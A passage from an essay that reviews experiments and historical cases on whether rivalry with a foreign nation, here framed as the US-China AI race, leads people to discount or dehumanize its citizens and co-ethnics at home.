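To look for moral exclusion, Mutz and Lee compared support for the two policies that gave the home country the same gain in jobs. The policies differed only in whether foreigners lost jobs or gained them too. Anyone who gives foreigners even a little weight has a reason to prefer that they gain. Canadians did prefer it, but Americans, on average, supported the two policies equally, which Mutz and Lee read as evidence of moral exclusion.

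The American average combines two opposing reactions, however. Months before the experiment, the researchers had asked people how trade affected jobs at home and in other countries. About half of the Americans, and 27% of the Canadians, said that it reduced jobs at home and increased them abroad, which Mutz and Lee classed as a zero-sum belief about trade. Americans who held this belief liked the policy slightly less when the partner gained too, while other Americans liked it more. The two reactions roughly cancelled out, so the flat average does not mean that a typical American ignores foreigners. Many Americans counted foreign gains as good, and many others seem to have counted them as slightly bad.

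Personality mattered as well. The researchers measured social dominance orientation, a person's approval of some groups ranking above others. Americans who scored high on it were more supportive than low scorers of the policy under which foreigners lost jobs, and less supportive of the one under which everyone gained. People with more empathy were less willing to support gains at home that hurt foreigners.

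None of this proves that believing in competition makes people care less about foreigners. Mutz and Lee assigned the trade policies at random, but they only measured people's beliefs about competition, and dislike of foreigners may have come first. Canada and the United States differ in size and dependence on trade as well as in attitudes to competition, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of those attitudes either. The question about jobs also identified people who thought their own country was losing. Resentment at losing could explain their answers, in which case Americans who believe their country is winning the AI race might react differently.

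Mutz and Lee also looked for the ratio of foreign to domestic jobs at which people liked a policy that eliminated jobs in their own country as much as one that eliminated jobs abroad. For Canadians, the ratio was about ten to one. Americans did not like the two policies equally even at 1,000 to one. The researchers suggested that, for Americans, no number of foreign jobs may justify losing one at home.

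The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Making the number of jobs a thousand times larger never changed average support by as much as one point on the four-point scale in either country. Mutz and Lee think that people judge trade on principle and pay little attention to amounts. If so, the Canadian figure of ten is not a stable measure of how people weigh foreign jobs against their own either, and someone who ignores the difference between ten jobs and 1,000 may still care about the foreigners. In the Iraq experiments, people paid attention to numbers for their own side but ignored them for the enemy, which is much better evidence of exclusion.

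People then explained their ratings, mostly in terms of fairness and who deserved the jobs. One American wrote, "The American people deserve more." Another asked why anyone from any country deserved a job more than anyone else.

### Wanting to beat China without hurting the Chinese

A trade experiment from August 2018 comes closer to the AI contest, because the rival was China, which was in a trade war with the United States. The researchers recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants considered a proposal to remove limits on Chinese imports and were told it would benefit both American and Chinese citizens. Others considered a proposal to impose limits and were told it would benefit Americans and harm Chinese citizens. The rest answered the same questions about an unnamed "Country X".

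When both sides would gain, Americans did not want China to gain more. Support for removing the limits was 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale among people who also read that Chinese citizens would benefit significantly more than Americans. The difference was 0.29 points for Country X, which could be due to chance. International relations scholars call this a concern with relative gains, meaning that people judge a deal by who gets more as well as by what they get themselves.

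Support for imposing limits fell by 0.57 points among people who read that Chinese citizens would lose significantly more than Americans would gain, and by 0.80 points when the losers lived in Country X. The drop for China indicates that people did not care only about relative gains, because they would then have welcomed heavy Chinese losses. When people explained their answers, the share who cited other people's welfare rose by 16 percentage points if the Chinese losses were large, and the share who gave a self-serving reason fell by the same amount. Mentions of possible retaliation did not increase, so fear of a Chinese response is unlikely to be the main explanation.

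The contrast between withholding a benefit and causing a loss is similar to the one in the laboratory studies that Brewer describes. It could also explain why Americans in the jobs experiments seemed indifferent to their trading partners. Their reluctance to harm the partner may have offset their wish to come out ahead.

Framing AI as a race with China may get around that reluctance. Officials usually present chip controls as a way to stop China from catching up, and rarely as a way to make Chinese people worse off. The 2018 experiment described gains and losses to Chinese "citizens", whereas AI rhetoric mostly refers to "China". An American who would not want to make a nurse in Chengdu poorer may see nothing wrong with slowing China down, even though the same policy could do both.

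Nationalists in the sample, however, were more eager to outgain China than to outgain Country X, and less troubled by Chinese losses. The experiment did not test the effect of the trade war, so these Americans might have cared more about Chinese losses before the trade war. Their answers do show that they still cared during a bitter economic contest.

### When the other team loses

To isolate the effect of competition, researchers have to assign it at random, which they can do with invented groups. Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (*Their pain gives us pleasure*, 2014) put people who had never met into online teams called the Eagles and the Rattlers, after the groups of boys in Sherif's study. They told some participants that the first team to complete 100 tasks would win a cash bonus. They told others that everyone would get the bonus once the two teams had completed 200 tasks between them,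 or that each team could earn it separately. Participants then read about small events in other players' lives that didn't affect the contest, such as stubbing a toe or finding a $5 bill, and rated how good and how bad each one made them feel.

Competition had a large effect. When the teams competed, people felt worse about a teammate's misfortune than a rival's, by about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary). The gap was about 0.4 when the teams earned their bonuses separately, and too small to tell from chance when they cooperated. Merely belonging to different teams therefore accounted for perhaps half of the gap under competition. People in competing teams also took more pleasure in rivals' misfortunes than in teammates', and were more annoyed by rivals' good luck. In *(Not) part of the team*, an experiment with invented teams in South Africa, participants likewise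 took more pleasure in the other team's pain.

The true effect of competition may differ from these figures because Cikara and colleagues excluded 74 people who gave the wrong answer when asked how the two teams were related. Only two of them had been in competing teams, and nearly all the others thought they were competing when they were not. Excluding them may have left the cooperating teams with people who were unusually ready to believe in cooperation. Their mistake also suggests that many people will assume two groups are rivals even after being told otherwise.

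On average, the competing players still felt more bad than good when something unpleasant happened to a rival. In a separate test, Cikara and colleagues asked 57 people how the players would feel about their own misfortunes, and participants expected rivals to mind as much as teammates. Competition thus reduced sympathy without making people think that rivals had fewer feelings, a belief that would have been closer to dehumanization.

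A second experiment, with 48 participants, added players who belonged to neither team. Participants felt as much sympathy for these players as for their own teammates, and less for rivals. If countries worked the same way, a contest between the United States and China would make Americans less sympathetic to Chinese people but not to Kenyans. However, the players without a team were only individuals, and people may be warier of a foreign nation than of a stranger without a team.

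Winning did not restore sympathy for the other side. Cikara and colleagues told 45 people, halfway through the ratings, that their team had pulled ahead by 97 points to 92. They told another 49 that their team had won. The gap between sympathy for teammates and sympathy for rivals hardly changed in either group. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which relies on the United States being generous to China after winning. But the samples were small, and people rated the losers within minutes of winning. The researchers say the beaten team may still have seemed threatening, and that more time or a tied result might have reduced the gap. They did narrow it by making the teams look less like two separate groups.

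### From vignettes to an AI contest

The experiments on lives and jobs told people what foreigners stood to lose, but people rarely get that information about AI policies. A voter who hears that new export controls will protect America's lead does not also hear how many Chinese hospitals will have to do without better diagnostic software. Mutz and Lee point out that many people have no clear idea how other countries are affected even by trade. Someone could therefore give a good deal of weight to Chinese people's losses when a survey describes them, but otherwise support harmful policies because those losses never occur to her. Surveys of this kind could make the public look more considerate than it is in practice.

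An AI contest also has less certain results than the policies in the trade experiments. Both countries might gain from new medicines, or both might lose control of the systems they build. Whether people see the contest as zero-sum depends partly on how others describe it. Cikara and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants were told they were competing, but the teams had existed for only a few minutes. The experiments about real countries did not try to change people's beliefs about competition. A closer test would randomly assign Americans to read about AI as a race or as shared work, and then have them choose between policies that help or hurt Chinese workers.

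The Iraq and trade experiments suggest that the result of such a test could depend heavily on what people think is at stake. People who think of AI as an industry may begrudge China its success and still object to hurting Chinese citizens. If they come to think of the AI contest as a war, as Palantir's chief technology officer already did in 2025, the worry is that they would be indifferent to Chinese deaths, as people were to Iraqi deaths.

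People in these experiments also made their choices in minutes and gave up nothing by agreeing to a foreigner's loss, whereas years of talk about a race might harden people's attitudes or bore them. Almost all of the participants in the experiments on lives and jobs were American, British or Canadian, so those experiments provide little evidence about how the same contest would affect people in China.

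## Does fear of the Chinese state become prejudice against Chinese people?

Americans who feel threatened by China also tend to think worse of Chinese people. In May 2021, He and Xie showed about 4,000 American adults a photograph of an East Asian man and asked them to rate how trustworthy, moral, competent and warm he seemed, from 1 to 7 (*The moral filter of patriotic prejudice*, 2022). The man was always the same Peking University professor, but the researchers randomly varied his stated city (Beijing, Tokyo or New York), his stated job (janitor, computer programmer or doctor) and his expression (happy, neutral or angry).

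On average, people rated the man's trustworthiness at 4.79 when he lived in Beijing, 5.10 when he lived in Tokyo and 5.12 when he lived in New York. Ratings of his morality followed the same pattern, and the gaps in competence and warmth were smaller. Participants trusted the man in Tokyo about as much as the man in New York, so the lower Beijing rating was not just a response to his living abroad. The Beijing gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, smaller than the effect of his expression, and 4.79 is still on the trusting side of the scale's midpoint.

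Near the end of the survey, He and Xie asked how serious a threat China posed to the American economy, security, democracy and way of life, and to Americans' privacy and intellectual property. They divided participants into thirds by their answers. The third who felt least threatened rated the man 0.19 points less trustworthy if he lived in Beijing rather than New York. The gap was 0.34 points in the middle third and 0.54 among those who felt most threatened. For morality, the gaps were 0.25, 0.27 and 0.49. The gap in competence grew much less with perceived threat, and the gap in warmth showed no consistent pattern. This is roughly what one would expect if suspicion of the Chinese government affected opinions of its citizens, because someone who fears Chinese spying has a reason to doubt the man's honesty but not his skill.

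A small gap in trust between the man in Beijing and the New Yorker doesn't always mean tolerance. The gap was smaller in counties that voted heavily for Trump in 2016 because people there trusted the New Yorker less than people elsewhere did, while trusting the man in Beijing about as much. In He and Xie's interpretation, residents of these counties tend to see all East Asians, including East Asian Americans, as one group of outsiders.

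### Which comes first, the fear or the prejudice?

Researchers He and Xie suggest that seeing China as a threat "propels" negative stereotypes of Chinese people. They assigned the man's city at random, so their experiment does show that living in Beijing lowered his ratings. But they only measured how threatened people felt, so the link between threat and stereotypes could have another cause. For example, the same television channel may have taught people both to fear China and to distrust Chinese people.

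Prejudice could also come before fear of the Chinese state. Medenica and Ebner, in *What Racial Bias Has to Do With War*, report that white Americans with racist beliefs are more likely to prefer military action to diplomacy against hostile countries whose people they see as nonwhite, particularly China. If prejudice makes people more willing to fight China, it could also make them quicker to believe that China is dangerous.

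Another problem is that participants answered the threat questions after seeing the man. If the man from Beijing made some of them more suspicious of China, they could have moved from the middle third into the most threatened third. That third would then include people who had reacted badly to him, with no matching people among those who saw the New Yorker, so the penalty would look larger than it was. Asking the questions just before showing the photograph would have reminded everyone of China, but asking them a few weeks earlier would have avoided both problems.

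### Messages assigned at random

Ralston (2023), in *American decline and anti-Asian American sentiment*, ran a randomized experiment with 1,220 Americans. Most of them read an invented news story in which a bipartisan panel of experts told Congress that the United States was declining relative to China in economic strength, military strength or prestige, depending on the version. No version blamed anyone for the decline. A control group read none of the stories.

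Participants then rated their agreement with six statements, such as "Asian Americans make the job market too competitive", for a total resentment score from 0 to 24. The military story raised the average score by 1.15 points and the economic story by 1.08. The prestige story raised it by 0.63, which could be due to chance, although the increase became statistically significant after Ralston adjusted for ideology, patriotism and feelings toward China. A rise of 1.15 points is about the same as every participant moving one step closer to agreement on one of the six statements. In a later summary, Ralston called the effects "modest". The stories did not increase resentment of Black Americans, so they had not simply made people more hostile to minorities in general.

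Three of the six statements are about Asian Americans competing or striving too hard. A reader worried about national decline could agree with them more strongly without wanting to exclude anyone. The United States was also losing ground in every version of the story, so the experiment can't show how people react to a rivalry they think their country is winning.

*Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a Stanford study, analysed CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020 and found that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often described a threat to the United States, while CNN focused on threats to other countries, populations and international institutions. In a preregistered experiment, stories about a Chinese threat increased both support for hawkish policies toward China and resentment of Asian Americans, especially among Republicans. It made no difference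 whether China was threatening the United States or another country. If the same is true of AI, presenting the contest as a defence of other democracies would not protect Asian Americans from this resentment.

Other experiments tested how a threat message affects a more practical judgement, the assessment of job applicants. In *Collateral Damage*, an article in The Diplomat, the researchers report that about 2,000 Americans read short texts on world events. The last text, assigned at random, covered a topic such as Chinese espionage in the United States, economic rivalry or the Chinese government's regulation of religion. Participants then assessed 18 fictitious applicants of various ethnic backgrounds, all born in the United States.

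Reading about espionage led participants to rate Chinese American applicants lower on qualities such as friendliness and trustworthiness. This happened when the job was marketing analyst or IT specialist at a government contractor, but not when it was teaching American history in a public school. Texts about China's domestic policies did not change any applicant's ratings. The researchers describe the bias they found as "limited in size and scope".

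In *How does the perception of China impact Americans' attitudes towards Asian Americans?*, Francis-Tan, one of the researchers, considers the results more consistent with statistical discrimination than with racial prejudice. Statistical discrimination means judging a person by what one believes about the average member of their group. An employer who thinks Chinese Americans are more likely than others to pass secrets to Beijing may reject a Chinese American applicant for an IT job but hire her as a teacher. The results for the teaching job fit this explanation, but it is harder to explain why applicants also seemed less friendly, since someone who passes secrets can still be friendly.

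The espionage text was about China, but it also lowered the ratings of Russian American applicants. The participants may have been thinking of hostile governments in general, in which case McInerney's history of anti-Asian images can't be the whole explanation. But the difference between discrimination based on dislike and discrimination based on estimated risk may not matter much to a Chinese American engineer, who loses the job because of what a foreign government did in either case.

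### Why a message about the virus had no effect

The main contrary evidence comes from the pandemic. *The Politicization of COVID-19 and Anti-Asian Racism in the United States* (Kim, 2023) reports another preregistered experiment. Kim recruited 2,025 Americans in May 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,852 who were white, Black or Latino. One group read about the spread of COVID-19 in the United States, a second read the same text with a note stressing that the virus came from China, and a control group read about sales of pet products.

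Neither virus message had a detectable effect on stereotypes of Chinese Americans or Asian Americans, on how favourably people saw them, or on resentment of Asian Americans. Nor did the messages more strongly affect Republicans, people who believed that racial categories are fixed, people who had lost their jobs in the pandemic, or people who lived in badly hit counties.

A small sample probably doesn't explain Kim's null result. Kim had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and Ralston's p-values imply that his military and economic stories had effects of roughly that size, if his four groups were about equal in size. Ralston also used the resentment scale that Kim had developed, and recruited participants through the same company. If their messages had been equally powerful, Kim would probably have found an effect. Either the messages or the times when people read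 them differed in some important way, or one of the results is a fluke.

Kim favours the explanation that attitudes toward Asian Americans are fairly stable, and that political rhetoric mostly encourages people to express or act on prejudices they already have. Violence could then rise without any change in average opinion. He also suggests that by May 2020 everyone knew where the virus came from, so a reminder could not have much effect. Observational research gives this some support. *COVID-19 coverage linked to rise in anti-Asian sentiment, especially among Trump supporters* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study that found that favourable attitudes toward Asians fell, and linked the fall to the severity of the pandemic and the intensity of news coverage, particularly when the coverage associated the virus with China.

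Participants may also have hidden their prejudice, as Kim acknowledges. But Ralston's participants had the same reason to hide theirs, and he still found an effect.

Another explanation is that Kim's message about the virus did not make China seem more threatening. It did not increase support for tough policies toward China, whereas the messages in *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* did. If Kim's message did not make people more afraid of the Chinese state, the experiment shows little about how such fear affects their opinions of Chinese people.

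Two experiments in *COVID-19, Perceived Foreign Interference, and Anti-Chinese Sentiment* (Tan and Tao, 2024) suggest that the effect of a message about the Chinese government on attitudes toward Chinese people depends on what the message says. The participants were 597 Americans and 544 Australians, surveyed in 2021 and again in 2022. In 2021, some participants read that the pandemic had started in Wuhan and that the Chinese government had covered it up for months. This did not change how warmly people in either country felt toward visitors from China or toward fellow citizens and permanent residents of Chinese heritage. In 2022, some participants read that the Chinese government had tried to extend its influence through its ties to the local Chinese community. Trust in Chinese Australians fell from 3.37 to 3.13 on a five-point scale. Trust in Chinese Americans fell from 3.52 to 3.38, a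 difference that could more easily be due to chance.

These drops are about 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations, similar in size to Ralston's effects. The two years aren't perfectly comparable, because Tan and Tao asked about warmth in one and trust in the other. The 2022 message also came close to accusing the people participants then rated. Someone who believed the accusation would have had a reason, though a poor one, to trust them less.

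Tan and Tao describe an earlier experiment by Dhanani and Franz in which messages stressing the virus's connection to China and the economic damage it caused worsened attitudes toward Asian Americans, but messages stressing the danger to health did not.

Most of the messages that had an effect told people that China was overtaking or endangering their country, or gave them a reason to suspect people with ties to China. A reminder of where a virus came from did little of either. But this explanation came after the results, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. If it is right, the AI contest is worrying, because American officials warn both that the country could fall behind and that China steals American technology. The accusation of theft that Vance made at the Paris summit, for example, is much closer to the espionage text than to Kim's message about the virus.

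None of the experiments with threat messages asked about people living in China. Tan and Tao asked about Chinese visitors, and the rest measured attitudes toward Americans of Asian descent. If fear of the Chinese state makes Americans resent their Asian American neighbours even slightly, one would expect it to affect their view of people in China at least as strongly. Tan and Tao's survey offers some support for this, since Americans felt much warmer toward citizens and permanent residents of Chinese heritage (71 degrees out of 100) than toward temporary visitors from China (55).

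### Measuring dehumanization

Resentment and distrust are milder than dehumanization. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) measures dehumanization in its most open form, using the picture of human evolution in which five silhouettes progress from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human. Participants move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how "evolved" they consider the average member of each group. Another 96 people gave nearly the same ratings without seeing the instructions, which could have encouraged harsh answers by stating that some people "seem no different than lower animals".

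Kteily and colleagues found that people who gave a group low scores were more likely to support torture and retaliatory violence against it. The scores also predicted many hostile attitudes even after the researchers controlled for ordinary prejudice. Americans' dehumanization of Arabs rose immediately after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013.

Americans rated Chinese people much higher than Arabs or Muslims on this scale. In a sample of 172 Americans, Americans scored 91.5, Japanese people 91.1, Chinese people 88.4, Arabs 80.9 and Muslims 77.6. The gap between Americans and Chinese people was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, and at least half of the participants gave Chinese people the full 100. South Koreans scored lower than Chinese people, at 86.9, even though South Korea is an American ally, so rivalry with China is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

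*Dehumanization During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Markowitz, Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues, 2021) reports two surveys of Americans from the spring of 2020, which used an eight-point version of the scale. In May, 17.7% of 723 participants rated Chinese people as less evolved than Americans, compared with 12.2% for Asians and 7.6% for Asian Americans. Some participants therefore distinguished between Chinese people and Americans of Asian descent.

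The researchers cannot tell whether the pandemic caused these figures, because they had no ratings from before it began and did not ask about Chinese people in the first survey. In May, Chinese people scored 7.00 on average and Americans 7.22, a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. Kteily and colleagues found a similar gap years earlier. The comparison is rough because the scales and samples differed, but it gives no sign that the first months of the pandemic made Americans in general more likely to dehumanize Chinese people.

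The average combines very different ratings from conservatives and liberals. Conservatives rated Chinese people 0.71 points below Americans, while liberals rated them 0.13 points above. About half of the difference between the two groups arose because conservatives rated Chinese people lower than liberals did, and the other half because they rated Americans higher. A researcher who looked only at the gap between ratings of Americans and Chinese people could mistake a high opinion of Americans for a low opinion of the Chinese.

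Markowitz and colleagues found that people who rated Chinese people below Americans tended to see the virus as less dangerous and were more likely to believe it was a leaked biological weapon. The researchers had predicted that the people most afraid of the virus would dehumanize Asians most. The findings are only correlations, and political conservatism may explain part of them, since conservatives were more likely to dehumanize.

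The Ascent of Man scale could also miss the kind of dehumanization most relevant to AI. It measures whether people see a group as apelike, whereas the stereotype McInerney describes is that Chinese workers are like machines. Psychologists call this mechanistic dehumanization and measure it by asking whether a group has traits such as warmth and emotion. Kteily and colleagues cite a study in which white Australians saw ethnic Chinese people as lacking these traits, yet rated them above their own group on traits that separate humans from animals, such as refinement. In another study they cite, Italians who saw Japanese people as more machine-like were less willing to help Japanese earthquake victims. An American could therefore rate Chinese engineers 100 out of 100 on the scale and still care less about what happens to them.

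### The missing experiment on AI

None of the threat messages in these experiments was about AI, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey about AI regulation. In December 2025, people in seven countries, including the United States and China, chose between different ways of regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. They generally preferred international collaboration to national control, so many may not see the contest as a reason for their country to act alone. But the survey measured opinions about regulation, and someone who dislikes Chinese people can still want a treaty with China.

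To fill this gap, researchers could first ask several thousand Americans about China and Chinese people. A few weeks later, they would randomly give each participant one of four versions of the same news about a new Chinese AI model. One would present it as ordinary industry news. The others would describe a race in which the United States was ahead, was falling behind, or was falling behind because China had stolen American technology. Comparing responses to the "ahead" and "falling behind" versions would show whether Ralston's results depend on national decline. The version about theft would show whether accusations of spying do additional harm.

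Participants would then rate the Chinese government, people in China, Chinese Americans and Korean Americans separately. Participants give up nothing by rating a group, so the researchers should also give each of them a $5 bonus and let them donate some of it to earthquake victims in Sichuan. They should measure both kinds of dehumanization and repeat the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasted.

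The experiment would need about 8,400 people, or 2,100 for each version, to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Kim aimed for about 600 per group because he was looking for an effect twice as large. A matching experiment in China could use stories about American chip controls and ask about Americans and about Chinese citizens who have studied in the United States.

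Even a large experiment could find no effect if most participants were already used to talk of an AI race. The first survey should therefore ask how much they have heard about it, because those who have heard very little would be the best group to test for an effect.

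## What did wars and attacks do to people linked with the enemy?

The threat messages in those experiments took minutes to read and changed people's ratings only slightly. Americans also lived through real wars and attacks in 1917, 1941 and 2001. Each time, people who shared an ancestry or religion with the enemy lost jobs, homes, liberty and sometimes their lives. The three cases show how far spillover can go, and their differences suggest what made it worse.

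### German Americans in the First World War

German Americans were as well regarded before World War I as almost any immigrant group. Immigrants from Germany and their children made up more than 10% of the population in 1910. Businessmen who ranked immigrant nationalities in 1908 put Germans above the English, as Ferrara and Fishback (2020) recount in *Discrimination, Migration, and Economic Outcomes*. Opinion began to turn against them after war broke out in Europe in 1914, especially once a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania the next year. Hostility peaked after the United States joined the war in April 1917.

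In December 1915, President Woodrow Wilson told Congress that some foreign-born citizens had "poured the poison of disloyalty into the very arteries of our national life". But when he asked for war in 1917, he said that the country had "no quarrel with the German people", and he described most German Americans as loyal. His distinction between Germany's government and its people, which many American officials now make about China, did little to protect German Americans.

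Newspapers called Germans "Huns", and crowds forced them to kiss the flag and buy war bonds. The American Protective League, a volunteer group with 250,000 members at its peak, watched for spies and disloyalty. In April 1918 a mob in Collinsville, Illinois, lynched a German immigrant named Robert Prager. Several of the men stood trial, and none went to prison. The government interned thousands of German citizens and seized German-owned companies, patents and other property worth over $500 million. Many schools stopped teaching German.

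Fear of spies can't explain all of Americans' hostility toward Germans during the First World War. *Taste-based discrimination evidence from a shift in ethnic preferences after WWI* (Moser, 2012) used the Metropolitan Opera's programmes to measure how Americans felt about Germans. Taste-based discrimination comes from dislike, unlike statistical discrimination. The share of operas by German composers fell from 43% to less than 7%, which fear of spies doesn't explain, since composers such as Wagner (who died in 1883) were already dead. By this measure, German Americans did not recover their old standing until the late 1920s. An earlier version of the paper (Moser, 2009) examined more than 5,000 applications to join the New York Stock Exchange and found that the war more than doubled the chance that the exchange would reject an applicant with a German-sounding name, relative to one with an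 Anglo-Saxon name.

Ferrara and Fishback traced more than 71,000 American soldiers who died in the First World War to their home counties. Newspapers in counties with more deaths were more likely to call Germans enemies or Huns, and to report that locals had tarred and feathered them. German-born residents then moved away from those counties. The deaths are a more likely cause than some older local problem, because Swedes and Italians did not leave and Germans had not been leaving the same counties between 1900 and 1910.

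The men who moved went 585 miles on average, and many left skilled work for farming. Manufacturing wages in the places they left fell by 1% to 7% and did not fully recover until 1940.

It took few deaths to have this effect. Even the fifth of counties with the highest death rates lost only 29 soldiers each on average. If grief and anger over local deaths were the main cause of the hostility, the AI contest lacks that cause, because it has not killed any American soldiers. But comparing counties can't show how much hostility there would have been without any deaths, and anti-German feeling was rising before American troops reached the front.

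Ferrara and Fishback summarize research by Vasiliki Fouka, who found that many German Americans anglicized their names and applied for citizenship. But in places that had banned German from schools, the children of German immigrants were later less likely to volunteer in the Second World War and more likely to marry within their own group. This attempt to force loyalty seems to have made some of them feel less American.

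### The removal of Japanese Americans

On 7 December 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and killed or wounded more than 3,500 Americans. Navy Secretary Frank Knox visited Hawaii and told reporters on his return that "the most effective Fifth Column work of the entire war was done in Hawaii". A fifth column is a group of residents who secretly help an invader. The claim was unfounded, according to the National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*, a chapter from a federal commission's report. Japanese consular officers had spied before the attack, and Knox may have confused this with sabotage by residents. In his written report the next day, he did not mention a fifth column and praised Japanese Americans who had fired machine guns at the attackers. West Coast newspapers still ran headlines such as "Fifth Column Treachery Told". One of Roosevelt's informants urged the White House to correct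 the story, but it did not do so promptly.

On 19 February 1942, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they designated. The Army used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and hold them in guarded camps. The stated reason was "military necessity", meaning the danger of sabotage and spying. General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, admitted that no sabotage had taken place but took this as a sign that it was coming.

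The people whose job was to find spies disagreed with him. Kenneth Ringle of naval intelligence estimated that about 3% of ethnic Japanese in the country, or 3,500 people, might act as saboteurs or agents, and said the authorities could identify them individually. J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, thought the demand for mass removal came from political pressure. A British intelligence officer pointed out that Japan probably employed more white agents than Japanese ones, so the removal would leave most of the danger.

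Most Americans supported the policy. In a poll from March and April 1942, reported by YouGov (2025), 93% approved of moving Japanese "aliens" away from the coast, and 59% approved of moving U.S. citizens of Japanese descent. Citizenship therefore mattered to many Americans, but the Army removed citizens and noncitizens alike. The poll came after Roosevelt had signed the order, so it doesn't show whether officials were following public opinion or leading it.

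Fred Korematsu, a welder born in Oakland, California, refused to leave, and a court convicted him. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three in *Korematsu v. United States*. The majority accepted the government's word that the removal was necessary and did not examine the evidence. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that the policy fell into "the ugly abyss of racism". In a separate case the same day, the Court ruled that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it accepted was loyal. People began to go home, and the last camp closed in March 1946, according to Gallup.

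In 1980 Congress set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians to review the facts. The commission concluded in its report, *Personal Justice Denied*, that military necessity had not justified the order, and blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". In 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction because government lawyers had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court. In 1988 Congress apologized and paid survivors compensation.

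Distrust also outlasted the danger. Japan's defeat at Midway in June 1942 ended any serious threat to the West Coast, but six months later 31% of westerners told Gallup that none of the people removed should ever come back, according to the Seattle Times' *Many Westerners Oppose Return of the Japanese* (1942). In May 1946, a quarter of Americans still believed that the average Japanese person in the United States was disloyal. By 2025, only 13% called the incarceration justifiable.

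### Germans, Italians and Hawaii in 1942

The United States was also at war with Germany and Italy, and the Army's first plans covered the citizens of all three enemies. The Pacific states had about 58,000 Italian and 22,000 German citizens, according to Digital History. The Japanese population there was about 41,000 immigrants and 71,000 American-born citizens. The Army removed nearly all the Japanese Americans but never attempted a mass removal of Germans or Italians. By mid-February 1942, the Justice Department had arrested 1,393 Germans and 264 Italians as individual suspects. The government interned nearly 11,000 German citizens between 1940 and 1948, according to Re-Imagining Migration's *The Anti-German Sentiment of World War I*, but millions of German Americans carried on with their lives.

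Racism explains the difference better than public fear alone. In a survey that officials kept confidential at the time, *Preliminary Results of Nation-Wide Survey of Public Opinion on Japanese Evacuation*, 47% named Germans as the most dangerous group of enemy aliens. Earlier laws had made the effects of racism worse by barring Japanese immigrants from citizenship. Few adults in their communities could vote, while politicians needed the votes of German and Italian Americans. Large numbers had not protected German Americans in 1917, but by 1942 many of them had given up the German newspapers, clubs and names that had once marked them out.

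Hawaii is an even stranger exception. It was the target of the attack, and nearly 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived there, more than 35% of the population. Yet the authorities took fewer than 2,000 of them into custody, according to the National Park Service's *Hawaii*. Historians usually explain this by the attitude of the local commander, General Delos Emmons, the need for workers, and the difficulty of shipping so many people to the mainland. *America's Two Japanese-American Policies* finds a serious flaw in this account and criticizes an early history for barely mentioning Hawaii's military government.

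Martial law in Hawaii brought curfews, censorship and military courts. It restricted everyone's freedom, which may have made singling out one group seem less urgent. Hawaii's experience shows that the mainland removal was not necessary for security, since the islands were closer to the enemy and had no such removal. It also suggests that a minority is safer when the economy cannot run without its members.

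### Muslims after 11 September 2001

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, President George W. Bush did what Roosevelt had failed to do. Six days after the attacks, he visited a mosque in Washington and said, "Islam is peace." The FBI still counted 481 anti-Islamic hate crimes that year, up from 28 in 2000. The figure fell to 155 in 2002 but has stayed well above its level before the attacks.

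These figures are incomplete, because local police report to the FBI voluntarily and many victims never go to the police. People may also have been more likely to report such crimes after the attacks, but that is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold rise. The count of anti-Islamic crimes misses victims whom attackers mistook for Muslims. Four days after the attacks, a gunman in Mesa, Arizona, killed Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh who owned a petrol station. The FBI had no separate category for crimes against Sikhs until 2015.

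Under the law, nationality was a reason for suspicion, despite what Bush said about Islam. The government detained 762 foreign citizens on immigration charges while the FBI looked for links to terrorism. In 2002 it began the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System. Men and boys aged 16 or over from 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities, had to give fingerprints and answer questions if they were in the United States on temporary visas. More than 80,000 men already in the country registered, and the government tried to deport over 13,000 of them. No known terrorism conviction resulted. The government stopped using the system in 2011 and abolished it in 2016.

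There were no mass camps this time, and the registration rules did not apply to American citizens. The memory of 1942 may have helped. After the attacks, Newsweek asked in a poll whether the government should put Arabs and Arab Americans under special surveillance like that of Japanese Americans in the Second World War. YouGov reports that 62% thought this would be a mistake and 30% supported it. The comparison was part of the question, so people might have answered differently without it.

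### Enemy civilians in wartime polls

In wartime polls, Americans were more hostile toward people in Japan than toward people in Germany. When pollsters asked in 1944 what to do with Japan after the war, 13% chose "kill all Japanese", according to Valentino's *Moral Character or Character of War?* (2016). Another poll that February asked how Americans would treat people living in each enemy country. Half favoured a friendly attitude toward Germans and 26% toward the Japanese, according to Bunk's *Defeating Death Only with Death*. The share choosing extermination was 2% for Germans and 10% for the Japanese.

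In September 1945, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 23% of Americans said that the United States should have quickly used many more atomic bombs "before Japan had a chance to surrender". These people seem to have wanted Japanese civilians to die as revenge or punishment. That goes beyond moral exclusion, because someone who gives foreign lives no weight would have no reason to want more bombs than victory required.

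Racism does not fully explain this indifference to civilian deaths, because people at war also accepted the deaths of civilians who looked like them. Valentino points out that there was virtually no public opposition to the bombing of German cities either. In October 1940 the British were evenly divided on whether to bomb German civilians. By April 1941, after months of German raids on British cities, 55% were in favour and 36% against. American attitudes to Germans and to the Japanese differed more over what to do to them after victory. But Japan had attacked American territory and Germany had not, so even that difference may not be purely racial.

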